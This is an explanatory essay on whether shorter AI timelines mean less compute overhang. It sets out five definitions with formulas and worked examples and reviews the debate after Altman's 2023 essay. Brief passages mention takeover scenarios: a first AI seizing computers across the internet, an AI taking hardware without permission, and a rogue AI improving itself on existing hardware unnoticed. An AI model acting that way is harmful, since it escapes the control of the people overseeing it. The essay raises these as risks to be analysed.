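# Do shorter AI timelines mean less compute overhang? How the answer depends on the definition

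## The claim and the background it needs

A "compute overhang" is, roughly, a stock of computing hardware that AI developers do not yet use to full effect and that could suddenly matter once they learn how. A dispute about it began in February 2023, when OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Altman meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. AGI could come soon or far in the future (short or long "timelines"), and the passage from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast (the speed of "takeoff"). Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to him easier to coordinate around and "more likely to lead to a slower takeoff due to less of a compute ...".

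Altman had described the same grid a month earlier, in an interview with Connie Loizos. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he calls short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest world and the one he most hopes for, but he does not explain why short timelines would be safer. One reader of the transcript found this the most surprising thing in it and guessed that geopolitics might be the reason. Altman added the argument about overhang in the February essay.

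Even there, the claim had only a minor place. In a reader's copy from the same month, the sentence appears in the opening part of the essay and again in the first footnote, which is attached to the remark that society cannot stop AGI's development forever. A version of OpenAI's page without the footnote text also lacks the sentence, but it keeps the footnote's marker, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI withdrew the claim.

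### Three links

Leaving coordination aside, Altman's argument is a chain:

1. If AGI arrives sooner, there is less compute overhang when it arrives.
2. If there is less compute overhang, takeoff is slower.
3. If takeoff is slower, the outcome is safer.

The question of whether shorter timelines mean less overhang concerns only step 1. Readers objected to this step because the opposite seemed true to many of them. The other two steps have their own literature, and it helps to know what supports them.

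The usual reasoning for step 2 goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project might grow by several orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. If there are no spare machines to buy, the developers have to wait for factories to make more.

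One member of the reading group doubted that such an easy gain would still be available. If hardware is cheap and helpful, it would be odd for a project to reach human-level AI without having already bought a lot of it. Another member suggested that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly does, so nobody could have used the hardware earlier, but admitted that the sudden jump would then need an explanation. Much of the later disagreement about overhangs is a version of this exchange.

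*Takeoff speeds report*, a 2023 study by Tom Davidson, gives several reasons for step 3. A slower takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It gives researchers longer to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do catastrophic harm. It also lets progress spread, so a single company or state is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

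Someone could accept all three steps and still not want AGI early, because early arrival leaves less time to prepare. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 reconstruction of the argument, answers this by adding the premise that time during takeoff is valuable enough to be worth giving up time before it. That premise is about safety research and politics, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what happens to the hardware.

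### Compute, and what people do with it

"Compute" is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that people use the word for chips, the software and buildings around them, and the number of calculations the chips perform. The number of calculations is the most useful sense for questions about overhang. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total computation in a job is measured in FLOP.

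AI developers use compute mainly to train models and to run them. In training, they feed a network of adjustable connections enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm changes the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training, which usually takes the most compute, lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, which specialists call inference, takes far less compute per use, but every new request needs compute again.

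Some rough arithmetic shows how different the two are. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the A100, a data-centre chip, at about 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten thousand of these chips perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, all of which could be used to train a single model. Suppose that model needs 10^15 FLOP per second to work at the pace of a person. (This is a standard mid-range estimate for the human brain, which *Takeoff speeds report* uses with a caveat about whether it is meaningful.) The same 10,000 chips can then run 1,000 copies of the model at once.

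The distinction between compute used to make an AI system and compute used to run it has become somewhat less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "reasoning systems", which solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This uses more compute each time they run, so extra running compute can improve a system's answers as well as run more copies of it.

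Copies of a weak model do not necessarily add up to a strong one, however many there are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to growth models that imply they do. Taken literally, such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research that each unit of compute used to run AI yields on those tasks. If the number of copies grows but the share of tasks does not, the tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck. For overhang, this means that the capacity to run more copies of a model is not interchangeable with the capacity to train a better one, even when the same chips could do either.

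### Why software counts as much as hardware

How much AI a given set of chips can produce depends on the methods used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a certain level of performance, so efficiency improves when less compute is needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress by estimating both how much less training compute a fixed capability requires over time and how much more capability a fixed amount of training compute yields.

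Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combines hardware and software in one quantity, "effective compute". For the largest training run in the world it is a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software is a multiplier here, so if methods improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 does the work of ten in 2020. Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment by about 2.5, which together give a little under four. With better algorithms included, it estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and calls this conservative. The algorithmic part is the least certain. Published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten, and Tadepalli finds that this rate accounts for more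 of the uncertainty about runaway AI progress than all the other inputs to the model combined.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would require 10^28 FLOP of training with today's methods, and that the largest run so far used 10^26. Developers could close the gap with a hundred times more hardware and the same methods, with methods a hundred times more efficient on the same hardware, or with a tenfold gain in each. These three routes might take equally long, but they would leave very different amounts of hardware in the world when AGI arrives, so the length of the timeline doesn't determine how much is left over.

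In Davidson's framework, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI even with 2020 methods, and better software only reduces that amount. He leaves discoveries of a wholly new kind out of the product, though they might make AGI possible where no realistic number of chips would have been enough before. If AGI depends on such a discovery, hardware can accumulate for years without bringing AGI closer.

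### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is the time from now until transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do by thinking. Many writers use "AGI" for about the same threshold. Takeoff is the period of fast improvement around or after the arrival of such AI, and writers differ on when it starts.

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human. On his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this definition alongside one from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that does not mention human-level AI. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he explains that he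 looks at the earlier period because he thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, and he expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

Davidson also starts early, measuring takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His simulations give a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. For takeoff as Bostrom defined it, from AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess is less than a year. So the same forecast implies a much shorter takeoff under Bostrom's definition than under Davidson's.

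In his February sentence, Altman uses roughly Bostrom's definition of takeoff, since he speaks of takeoff from the initial AGI to its successors. His claim therefore depends on the overhang that exists when the first AGI appears. Under Christiano's definition or Davidson's, takeoff would already include some of the chip buying prompted by useful but weaker AI, and a large overhang might be used up by the time AGI arrived.

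Short timelines and slow takeoffs can also go together for a reason unrelated to spare chips. *Takeoff speeds report* notes in passing that, for a fixed AGI compute requirement, a slower takeoff goes with an earlier AGI, because the systems that come before AGI do more to speed up research. Altman attributed the link between short timelines and slow takeoffs to less overhang. Since the link would hold without that mechanism, it doesn't by itself support his claim.

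### Ovens and a recipe

The worry behind Altman's sentence can be illustrated by a town that buys a few more ovens every year while its bakers look for a recipe for a new kind of bread. If they find it in thirty years rather than next year, the town will have many more ovens, and the new bread could be everywhere within days. Similarly, the longer AI researchers search, the more computing hardware will be ready to use when they succeed.

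But the bakers may have been testing their recipes in two or three ovens, because nobody lends a whole bakery for an unproven recipe. If they find the right recipe next year, nearly all the town's ovens will still be baking something else, and the bakers can take them over in a week. If the search takes another decade, with bigger trials each year, they might already be using every oven in town when they find it, and they would need more ovens to bake more bread.

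"Compute overhang" has been used to mean all the chips that exist when advanced AI arrives, only the chips that nobody has yet used for it, and one or two other things. A later arrival gives the total more time to grow, while an early arrival leaves some chips not yet used for advanced AI. These can both be true.

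## What people have meant by "compute overhang"

Most early writers said "hardware overhang", meaning the hardware left over once somebody writes the software for a human-level AI. Later writers used the phrase, often as "compute overhang", in arguments about training runs, better algorithms and legal limits on compute, and its meaning shifted.

### How the term spread

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) consider what follows if software is the hard part of AI. They start from an argument that several AI researchers had made. It held that hardware would pass the power of the human brain within a few decades and that cheap hardware of that power would lead to the right software within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

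The doubtful step is the one from hardware to software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post from the day after the talk, points out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Perhaps AI depends on rare inventions that come one after another, so ten thousand people can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten. Hardware would then keep growing well past the point where it could run a human-level AI. When somebody made the last invention, there would be a "hardware overhang", meaning enough capacity to immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or bigger version. If hardware is the limit instead, the first AI uses nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, so there is little overhang.

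Some people worried about AI were soon using the phrase. A speaker quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) warns that every year without the right algorithm adds to the overhang. In the speaker's view, the first AI would probably start on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and it would also have an internet full of other computers to take over. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used "computing overhang" in much the same sense in their essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*.

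Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a larger audience in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's summary of a later chapter, Bostrom expects faster hardware progress to leave a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so cause a faster intelligence explosion. People would have less time to respond and less chance of limiting the hardware an AI could reach. Small projects, which may care less about safety, would be more likely to succeed. The chapter also considers brain emulations, which are detailed software imitations of particular brains. These might leave less overhang than other kinds of AI because they might use hardware less efficiently. So the size of an overhang in Bostrom's sense depends on both how much hardware one AI needs and how many chips exist.

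AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) turned this usage into a definition. There is a hardware overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for them. In that case, as soon as there is one powerful AI, there are probably a great many. If the software comes while suitable hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

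*Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, uses nearly the same term for a different situation, in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms, which required no stockpile of chips, accounted for the remaining factor of 43,000. The entry also describes AGIs that need only a small fraction of the available hardware and could therefore copy themselves widely, which is close to Bostrom's meaning.

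By 2023 researchers were using several definitions, and Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) proposed that they either drop the term or define it every time. When Stein-Perlman asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, their answers differed, but the most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. If the term had to have one official meaning, he thought the best candidate was the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter listed seven things they had used the term for, and suspected they had forgotten others. Some items are effects of an overhang rather than the overhang itself, such as the likelihood that "a couple hackers in a garage" make a breakthrough, or that controls on compute change the course of AI research.

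### Five meanings and their formulas

Five meanings cover most of these uses. The names of the first four are labels for ideas that their users usually just call "overhang".

| Meaning | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Copies overhang | hardware stock / hardware needed to run one copy | How many copies of the first transformative AI existing hardware could run on arrival |
| Scale-up headroom | largest quickly attainable training run / largest actual training run | How many times larger developers could quickly make the largest run |
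| Efficiency gap | compute used / compute needed with soon-findable methods | How much less compute the first transformative AI would need with better algorithms that people could soon find |
| Insight overhang | probability that (compute needed after a new insight < largest quickly attainable training run) | The chance that a new algorithm makes transformative AI possible at less than the largest attainable training scale |
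| Enough hardware already exists | existing hardware ≥ hardware needed with some possible method | Whether the world already has the chips for human-level AI, if only somebody knew how to use them |

The first three are ratios. A scale-up headroom of 1 means the largest run is already as large as anyone could quickly make it, and an efficiency gap of 1 means no better method is within reach. The insight overhang is a probability between 0 and 1, and the last meaning is either true or false. The five meanings also apply at different times. Scale-up headroom applies in any year when people train models. The insight overhang applies to the years before transformative AI, and the copies overhang and the efficiency gap apply after it arrives.

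### Copies overhang

Shulman and Sandberg, Bostrom, and AI Impacts share this meaning. Both parts of the ratio are speeds, in FLOP per second, so the 10,000 A100 chips in the earlier example gave a copies overhang of 1,000.

For the same AI, the number could differ by orders of magnitude depending on whose hardware is counted. The count might include only the cluster that trained the model, all the chips the developer owns or can rent, or every suitable chip in the world. AI Impacts counts hardware that people can divert to AI. The 2011 warning about an internet full of computers also covers hardware that an AI might take without permission.

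There are also two different reasons why the stock might be large. In the older arguments, chips accumulate around the world for other purposes while researchers look for the right software. In machine learning, developers need a huge cluster to train a model, and when training ends they can use the cluster to run it. This second kind of overhang can arise even if nobody outside the AI industry has spare chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "overhang" for both kinds.

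According to a reply on AI Impacts' blog, people seem to use "overhang" less often than they once did to mean that running a model takes little compute. But devrandom (2024) still uses it this way in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, explicitly adopting AI Impacts' definition and applying it to the training cluster. If AGI comes from something like today's language models, devrandom argues, the hardware that trained it could run about a million copies as soon as training finished.

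### Why larger training runs leave room for more copies

A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) points out that a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

Let N be the number of parameters in a language model, the adjustable strengths of its connections. Let D be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because after each pass through the network the computer has to work backwards to find out how to adjust every parameter, and this costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. So:

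training compute = 6 × N × D

running compute per token = 2 × N

How much data should a model of a given size have? In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed training budget, developers got the best results with about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule is now history, for reasons that come up below, but it makes the calculation simple. With D = 20N:

training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

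Training compute therefore grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to run the model grows in proportion to its size. So the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute used to train it.

Suppose a training run uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Dividing the FLOP by 120 gives N² = 10^24, so the model has 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and its training data contains 2 × 10^13 tokens. The cluster must perform about 1.4 × 10^19 useful operations per second to finish the run in that time. One copy of the finished model, working at 50 tokens a second, needs 2 × 10^12 × 50 = 10^14 operations per second. The cluster that trained the model can therefore run about 140,000 copies of it.

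If the developer instead uses 100 times as much training compute, again over 100 days, the cluster has to be 100 times faster. The model has only 10 times as many parameters, so each copy needs 10 times as much hardware, and the new cluster can run 10 times as many copies as the old one, about 1.4 million.

The same result has a form that is easier to reason about. Dividing the cluster's speed by the needs of one copy, N cancels out:

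copies = 3 × training tokens / tokens one copy handles in the time training took

In the example, a copy working at 50 tokens a second for 100 days would process 432 million tokens. The training run processed 20 trillion, about 46,000 times as many, and each took three times as much compute as a token in ordinary use. The cluster can run so many copies because it had to process all that text in a few months. A commenter on devrandom's post pointed out that if developers train a model with ten times as many parameters on the same data, training and running it both take ten times as much compute, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The ratio rises because developers normally train larger models on more data.

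The square-root rule for copies assumes that training runs stay about the same length. If the developer got the hundredfold increase by training for 100 times as long on the original cluster, it would have no extra hardware at the end, but each copy would need ten times as much, so the number of copies would fall to about 14,000. That run would take 27 years, so in practice large increases in training compute need more chips.

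The formula also assumes equal hardware utilisation, meaning that chips reach the same fraction of their theoretical top speed when running the model as when training it, which is only roughly true. According to devrandom, an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 2.8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a little under 30% of the chip's top speed of about 10^15. If the same chip managed 40% during training, the true number of copies would be about 70% of what the formula gives, a small error compared with the others in this kind of estimate.

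devrandom's own count is for Llama 3, a model that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 such chips. At 40 tokens a second per copy, each chip can run 50 copies of the 70-billion-parameter version, which makes 1.2 million for the cluster. This is far more than the 140,000 in the example, though the model is much smaller than the trillion-parameter one. Most of the difference is due to the cluster being very large for this model. At the speed devrandom gives for running it, 24,000 chips could do all of its training in about 11 days.

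Llama 3 also shows why the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is out of date. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. Developers who expect to run a model heavily have good reason to do this, since a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. With ten times as much data per parameter, the same training compute produces a model about a third of the size, and the same cluster can run about three times as many copies. The square-root relation still holds if developers keep the new ratio of data to parameters as they scale up.

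### Scale-up headroom

Stein-Perlman prefers to define compute overhang as how much more compute developers could quickly put into training, regardless of what the models cost to run. *Cruxes for overhang* gives a slightly broader definition, in which there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, especially by scaling up training. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude. If the largest training run so far used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a developer could arrange one of 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP within a few months, the overhang is a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude.

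The amount of headroom depends heavily on what "quickly" means. Almost any run would count as attainable within ten years, because a developer could build new data centres in that time, but within a week it could use little more than the chips it already had in place. A figure for headroom therefore means little without a stated period. Two people who agree about every fact can still disagree about the headroom if one is thinking of a month and the other of two years.

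A developer that has the chips may also not be able to use them well. Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. In one, developers can convert money efficiently into training compute, and capability depends on training compute alone, so a hundredfold increase has its full effect at once. In the other, spending on runs much larger than any in the past is almost worthless. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. He notes that a 10^28 FLOP run would go better if the developer had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, because people learn from each increase in scale. The ratio of FLOP therefore probably overstates how much capability a sudden increase would bring.

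One commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* objected that this proposal has little to do with hard and soft takeoff, the subject Bostrom was discussing when he used the term. This seems only partly right. A developer that reaches AGI with headroom left can train a much larger successor without waiting for new factories, and buying more hardware was one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid improvement after human-level AI. But headroom and the number of copies are different quantities, and they can move in opposite directions. A developer that moves to a cluster 100 times larger reduces its headroom by a factor of 100 but, by the square-root rule, can run ten times as many copies.

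### Efficiency gap

The same commenter suggested separating overhangs that exist before AGI from those that exist after it. "Post-AGI compute overhang" would describe the room left for better algorithms after people build the first AGI with methods far from the best possible. The commenter first called this a gap in compute. When Stein-Perlman asked what the second of the two quantities was, the commenter redefined it as the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a more efficient design that uses the same training compute, which AI-aided research could soon discover.

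The two versions describe the same progress, the first at a fixed level of capability and the corrected one at a fixed amount of compute. The first version is easier to quantify, as a ratio of two amounts of compute. If the first AGI took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and researchers could within a year find methods that would train an equally capable system with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the efficiency gap is a factor of 100. The commenter thought it "quite straightforward" that shorter timelines would make this kind of overhang smaller, and wondered whether this was the kind Altman meant.

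A large efficiency gap can exist without any spare hardware. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run, so the copies overhang is close to 1. But if that AI is clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, there might soon be a thousand AIs, each thinking far faster than people do. As evidence that such improvements are possible, the website points out that a human being needs about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre needs as much as a small city. This comparison shows that physics allows much more efficient thinking, but it gives little indication of how soon anybody, human or AI, could find the methods, and the efficiency gap counts only methods that people could find soon.

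Better training methods do not always reduce the hardware needed to run a model. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a hundredfold reduction in training compute would come from training a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the data, and the same chips could run ten times as many copies. If the whole reduction came from better data for a model of the same size, each copy would need as much hardware as before.

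### Insight overhang, and whether enough hardware already exists

Stein-Perlman's friends most often said that "compute overhang" means enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, but he rejected this definition. When a reader who found the concept useful asked what was wrong with it, Stein-Perlman replied that with arbitrarily good methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. The statement is then true almost regardless of how many chips exist. A claim about hardware is relevant only when it assumes a particular level of algorithmic progress.

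The commenter who had proposed the split between pre-AGI and post-AGI overhangs agreed that the concept is useless if people can't discuss the probability of finding the efficient methods, but thought that they can. In the commenter's view, it is meaningful and important to ask whether one or a few easy insights would suddenly let developers build AGI with far less compute than the biggest training runs so far have used. In another comment, the same person defined "pre-AGI compute overhang" slightly differently, as the extent to which it is possible that somebody invents an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled training to the largest attainable size. The insight overhang in the table comes from this definition.

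The first version compares the compute needed for AGI with the largest run to date, while the second compares it with the largest run developers could quickly manage. Suppose the largest run so far is 10^26 FLOP, developers could quickly manage 10^28, and a new insight would reduce the compute needed for AGI from 10^30 to 10^27. Since 10^27 falls between the two runs, this is an overhang only by the second version. The commenter's "pre-AGI" overhang also includes a case that needs no special insight, in which current algorithms with obvious adjustments would already produce AGI for less than the cost of a Manhattan Project. "Insight overhang" covers only the case where a discovery is missing.

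The commenter admitted that the concept is fuzzy. Even someone who knew every possible design for an AGI would not know how long human researchers would take to find the good ones. A forecaster can partly deal with this by naming a period, such as a 20% chance that a sufficient insight comes within five years. This estimate is still a judgement about research that nobody has done yet, so it is less certain than a count of chips. But it addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint, because it replaces "some possible method" with methods that people have a realistic chance of finding.

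Another way to rescue the idea is to specify the method. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for example, asks how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, a measure that Davidson's framework also uses. The claim that the world has that much hardware is then no longer automatically true. Whether it does is a definite question, although nobody knows the answer yet.

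Stein-Perlman added that what matters for forecasts and decisions is how much hardware developers are using and how much a developer could use if it wanted to, rather than the global supply. This makes sense for training runs, since a chip in a games console won't help train a frontier model. It is less convincing for the copies overhang, because copies of a finished model can run separately on many scattered machines, and hardware that was useless for training the model may be suitable for running it.

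## The case that earlier arrival means less overhang

Altman explained his claim in only one sentence, so most of the case for it comes from people who tried to reconstruct his reasoning. Several of them doubted the arguments they came up with.

### Ten more years of hardware

When Altman's essay appeared on LessWrong in February 2023, one reader asked how short timelines could mean less overhang when developers still had so much room to use more compute. Another replied that if people put off work on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that the system could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The second reader thought Altman was implying that a superintelligent system either couldn't run on current hardware or would need so many chips that everyone would notice.

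This is an argument about the copies overhang. If compute per dollar grows at the rate given earlier, a factor of 1.5 a year, hardware will be about 58 times cheaper in ten years. A system that takes 1,000 chips to run today would then cost as much to run as a small cluster of 17 chips does now. Getting it onto a laptop would probably take better software as well. The reader hadn't counted this but expected better software to make it even easier for small projects to build something dangerous. The 2023 reconstruction of OpenAI's case contains a similar worry. AI development now takes so much compute that it's obvious who is doing it, but that might not last.

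The reply depends on two assumptions. One is that hardware keeps improving at its usual pace while nobody works on AGI. The other is that an AGI built after the delay needs no more compute than one built now.

The reader who asked the question accepted the argument in this form, though they found "compute overhang" a confusing name for it. They suggested distinguishing a timeline in which researchers need ten years of work to build AGI from one in which they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. An AGI that takes ten years of work would need more training compute with 2020 algorithms, and it may also need more hardware to run. If each copy needed 58 times as much compute to run, the savings from cheaper chips would disappear.

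Under the square-root rule, an AGI that is harder to build could still arrive in more copies. Another commenter argued in 2024 that the overhang therefore grows the later the "final" model comes. In their example, a model takes a hundred million chips to train and fewer than a hundred to run, so when training ends its developer has enough chips to run millions of copies. The commenter noted that the rule would not hold for many other kinds of AI. For systems that resemble today's language models, though, this seems a better argument than the ten-year delay, because nobody has to stop working for it to apply and AGI only has to come late because it needs a bigger training run.

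### Sudden jumps in supply

The 2023 reconstruction is more cautious, calling it "plausible" that compute overhang is low now relative to later. Its two authors did not work at OpenAI, had not spoken to its leaders and did not fully accept the case they were setting out. They suggest that an advance in computing technology or a sudden increase in funding could cause a jump in the supply of compute. Regulation that caps training runs could also create an overhang.

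Overhang here mainly means scale-up headroom. If investors suddenly give a developer ten times as much money and there are chips to buy, the developer's headroom grows about tenfold.

But developers will use up that headroom if they have time, so a jump matters only if AGI arrives soon after it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump in any year, and developers take two years to use up the headroom from each one. The chance that AGI arrives within two years after a jump is then 19%, whether it arrives in five years or twenty. The chance is lower only if AGI arrives in the next year or so and there hasn't been a recent jump. A longer wait is more dangerous in general only if jumps become larger or more frequent over time.

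This is doubtful for investment, which depends on how well AI is doing. In *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that GPT-6 might cost $75 billion to train. He thought nobody would want to pay that if GPT-5 was a disappointment, but that it would look like a bargain if GPT-5 was close to human level and revolutionising entire industries. If so, the jump in capital comes when AI gets close to AGI, whether that is early or late. A breakthrough in chip technology depends less on the state of AI, so it's a better example for the reconstruction, but there is no obvious reason to expect one in the 2040s rather than the 2020s.

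One commenter objected to the assumption that hardware progress is fixed and steady. Chips come from a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, so a few players might be enough to slow production, and the commenter thought this would be easier to coordinate than a slowdown in software. If production slowed, AGI could arrive later without a larger stock of chips available when it does.

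The reconstruction also includes the practical conclusion that a leading company might do best to use up all the available overhang even if this brings AGI forward, especially if AGI comes only moderately sooner or takeoff becomes much longer. This idea differs from avoiding future jumps, and Alexander had already worked out a version of it for software.

### Using up the easy software gains

Alexander calls his version "the compute argument" in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his response to Altman's essay. He had not asked OpenAI about its reasoning and was guessing from debates he had heard.

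Alexander supposes that people could probably deal with an AI a little smarter than they are, say with an IQ of 200, but perhaps not with one that had an IQ of 1000. They would therefore want as much time as possible between the two. That would give safety researchers longer to work with dangerous but manageable systems. The AIs might also do some of the research themselves, since at that level they would probably still be on people's side most of the time.

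If researchers do a lot of work now, they will find most of the easy improvements to algorithms and get closer to the best possible ones. After that, progress depends on buying computers, which is slow and conspicuous. A company that has just spent $100 million on hardware will need a while to raise $1 billion for the next cluster, and if terrorists or a rogue AI place a $1 billion order with Nvidia, somebody will probably notice. If researchers do little work now, an IQ-200 AI could find the easy improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 on the hardware it already has, without anyone noticing.

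The argument is about the efficiency gap. Suppose AGI would take 10^30 FLOP to train with today's methods, and the best methods that anyone could soon find are 10,000 times more efficient. If researchers improve their methods by a factor of 1,000 before AGI arrives, they can train it with 10^27 FLOP, and it has only a factor of 10 left to discover. If they improve them by just a factor of 10, training takes 10^29 FLOP, so AGI arrives later and has a factor of 1,000 left to discover.

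A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* thought it straightforward that shorter timelines shrink this gap, but did not say why. Alexander's argument gives a reason, but it applies only if timelines are short because people did more research. If AGI comes early because it turns out to be easy, researchers will have spent less time looking for better methods, and more of them will be left to find.

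The argument also depends on good ideas becoming scarcer as research goes on. If each discovery leads to several more, research today won't leave less for the AGI to find. And even if human researchers run out of easy improvements, an AGI might not, since what is hard for people may be easy for an AI that can run thousands of experiments at once. A commenter on Alexander's 2024 essay imagined an AI that fills a vast data centre and then designs another, about as smart as itself, that runs on an old smartphone. If such a design exists and human researchers are unlikely ever to find it, ten more years of their work would not change the gap much.

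Christiano has made a related argument about scale. He thinks the world would probably have been better off if researchers had built GPT-3 in 2010 rather than 2020. AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further scaling would then have been slower, because developers would already have been doing bigger training runs and would have made the easy improvements. In his example, earlier progress leaves less scale-up headroom and a smaller efficiency gap.

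Alexander restated OpenAI's position in similar terms in 2024. If developers always build the most capable AI that current chips allow, AI can improve no faster than the chip supply, which naturally grows slowly. By his own very rough estimates, training GPT-4 had used about 1/2,000 of the world's computing capacity, and each new generation would need about 30 times as much compute as the last. GPT-6 would therefore need 900 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is nearly half of the world's capacity if that capacity stayed the same, leaving almost no headroom. Alexander assumed that the world's computing capacity grows tenfold every five years, so the chips for another thirtyfold increase would take more than seven years to arrive. If better algorithms contributed another factor of ten every five years, as he also assumed, the wait would still be nearly four years.

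### Whether the time comes back

Alexander did not believe OpenAI's plan would work. He wrote that it would be worthwhile only if giving up time now gained time later, a little time later was worth a lot of time now, and everybody did their part when the moment came, and he was sceptical of all three.

His evidence on buying time is about competition between companies. DeepMind thought it was building up a lead, and OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months of its advances, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models and small startups had comparable image generators. This is good evidence against what Alexander calls "the race argument", in which careful developers build a lead now so that they can slow down later. It has little bearing on the compute argument, which doesn't require anyone to be ahead. If anything, many competitors would use up the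 easy software improvements faster.

A commenter on the 2023 reconstruction guessed how much time might be regained later, using a six-month pause as an example. If hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, and only hardware improves during the pause, developers resume with three months of stored-up progress. Avoiding the pause would therefore lose six months now and gain three months later. Christiano uses the same ratio as an illustration. Losing a year now to gain half a year later is an even trade if later time is twice as valuable.

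Alexander's essay reports that over the previous year, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. At Christiano's break-even value, takeoff would have to last six years longer to make up for the lost twelve. An extra 1.2 years would be enough if time near the end is worth ten times as much as time now, which is roughly how Christiano compares work done closer to a catastrophe with most safety work so far. Faster research doesn't account for all twelve years, though. Forecasts also change when people learn that a problem is easier than they thought, and Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

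On the value of later time, Alexander reported that the safety researchers he talked to already had all the work they could handle with existing AIs. One said that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Christiano similarly thinks faster progress probably went from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. On both views, the argument is more convincing for the years before Altman made it than for the years after.

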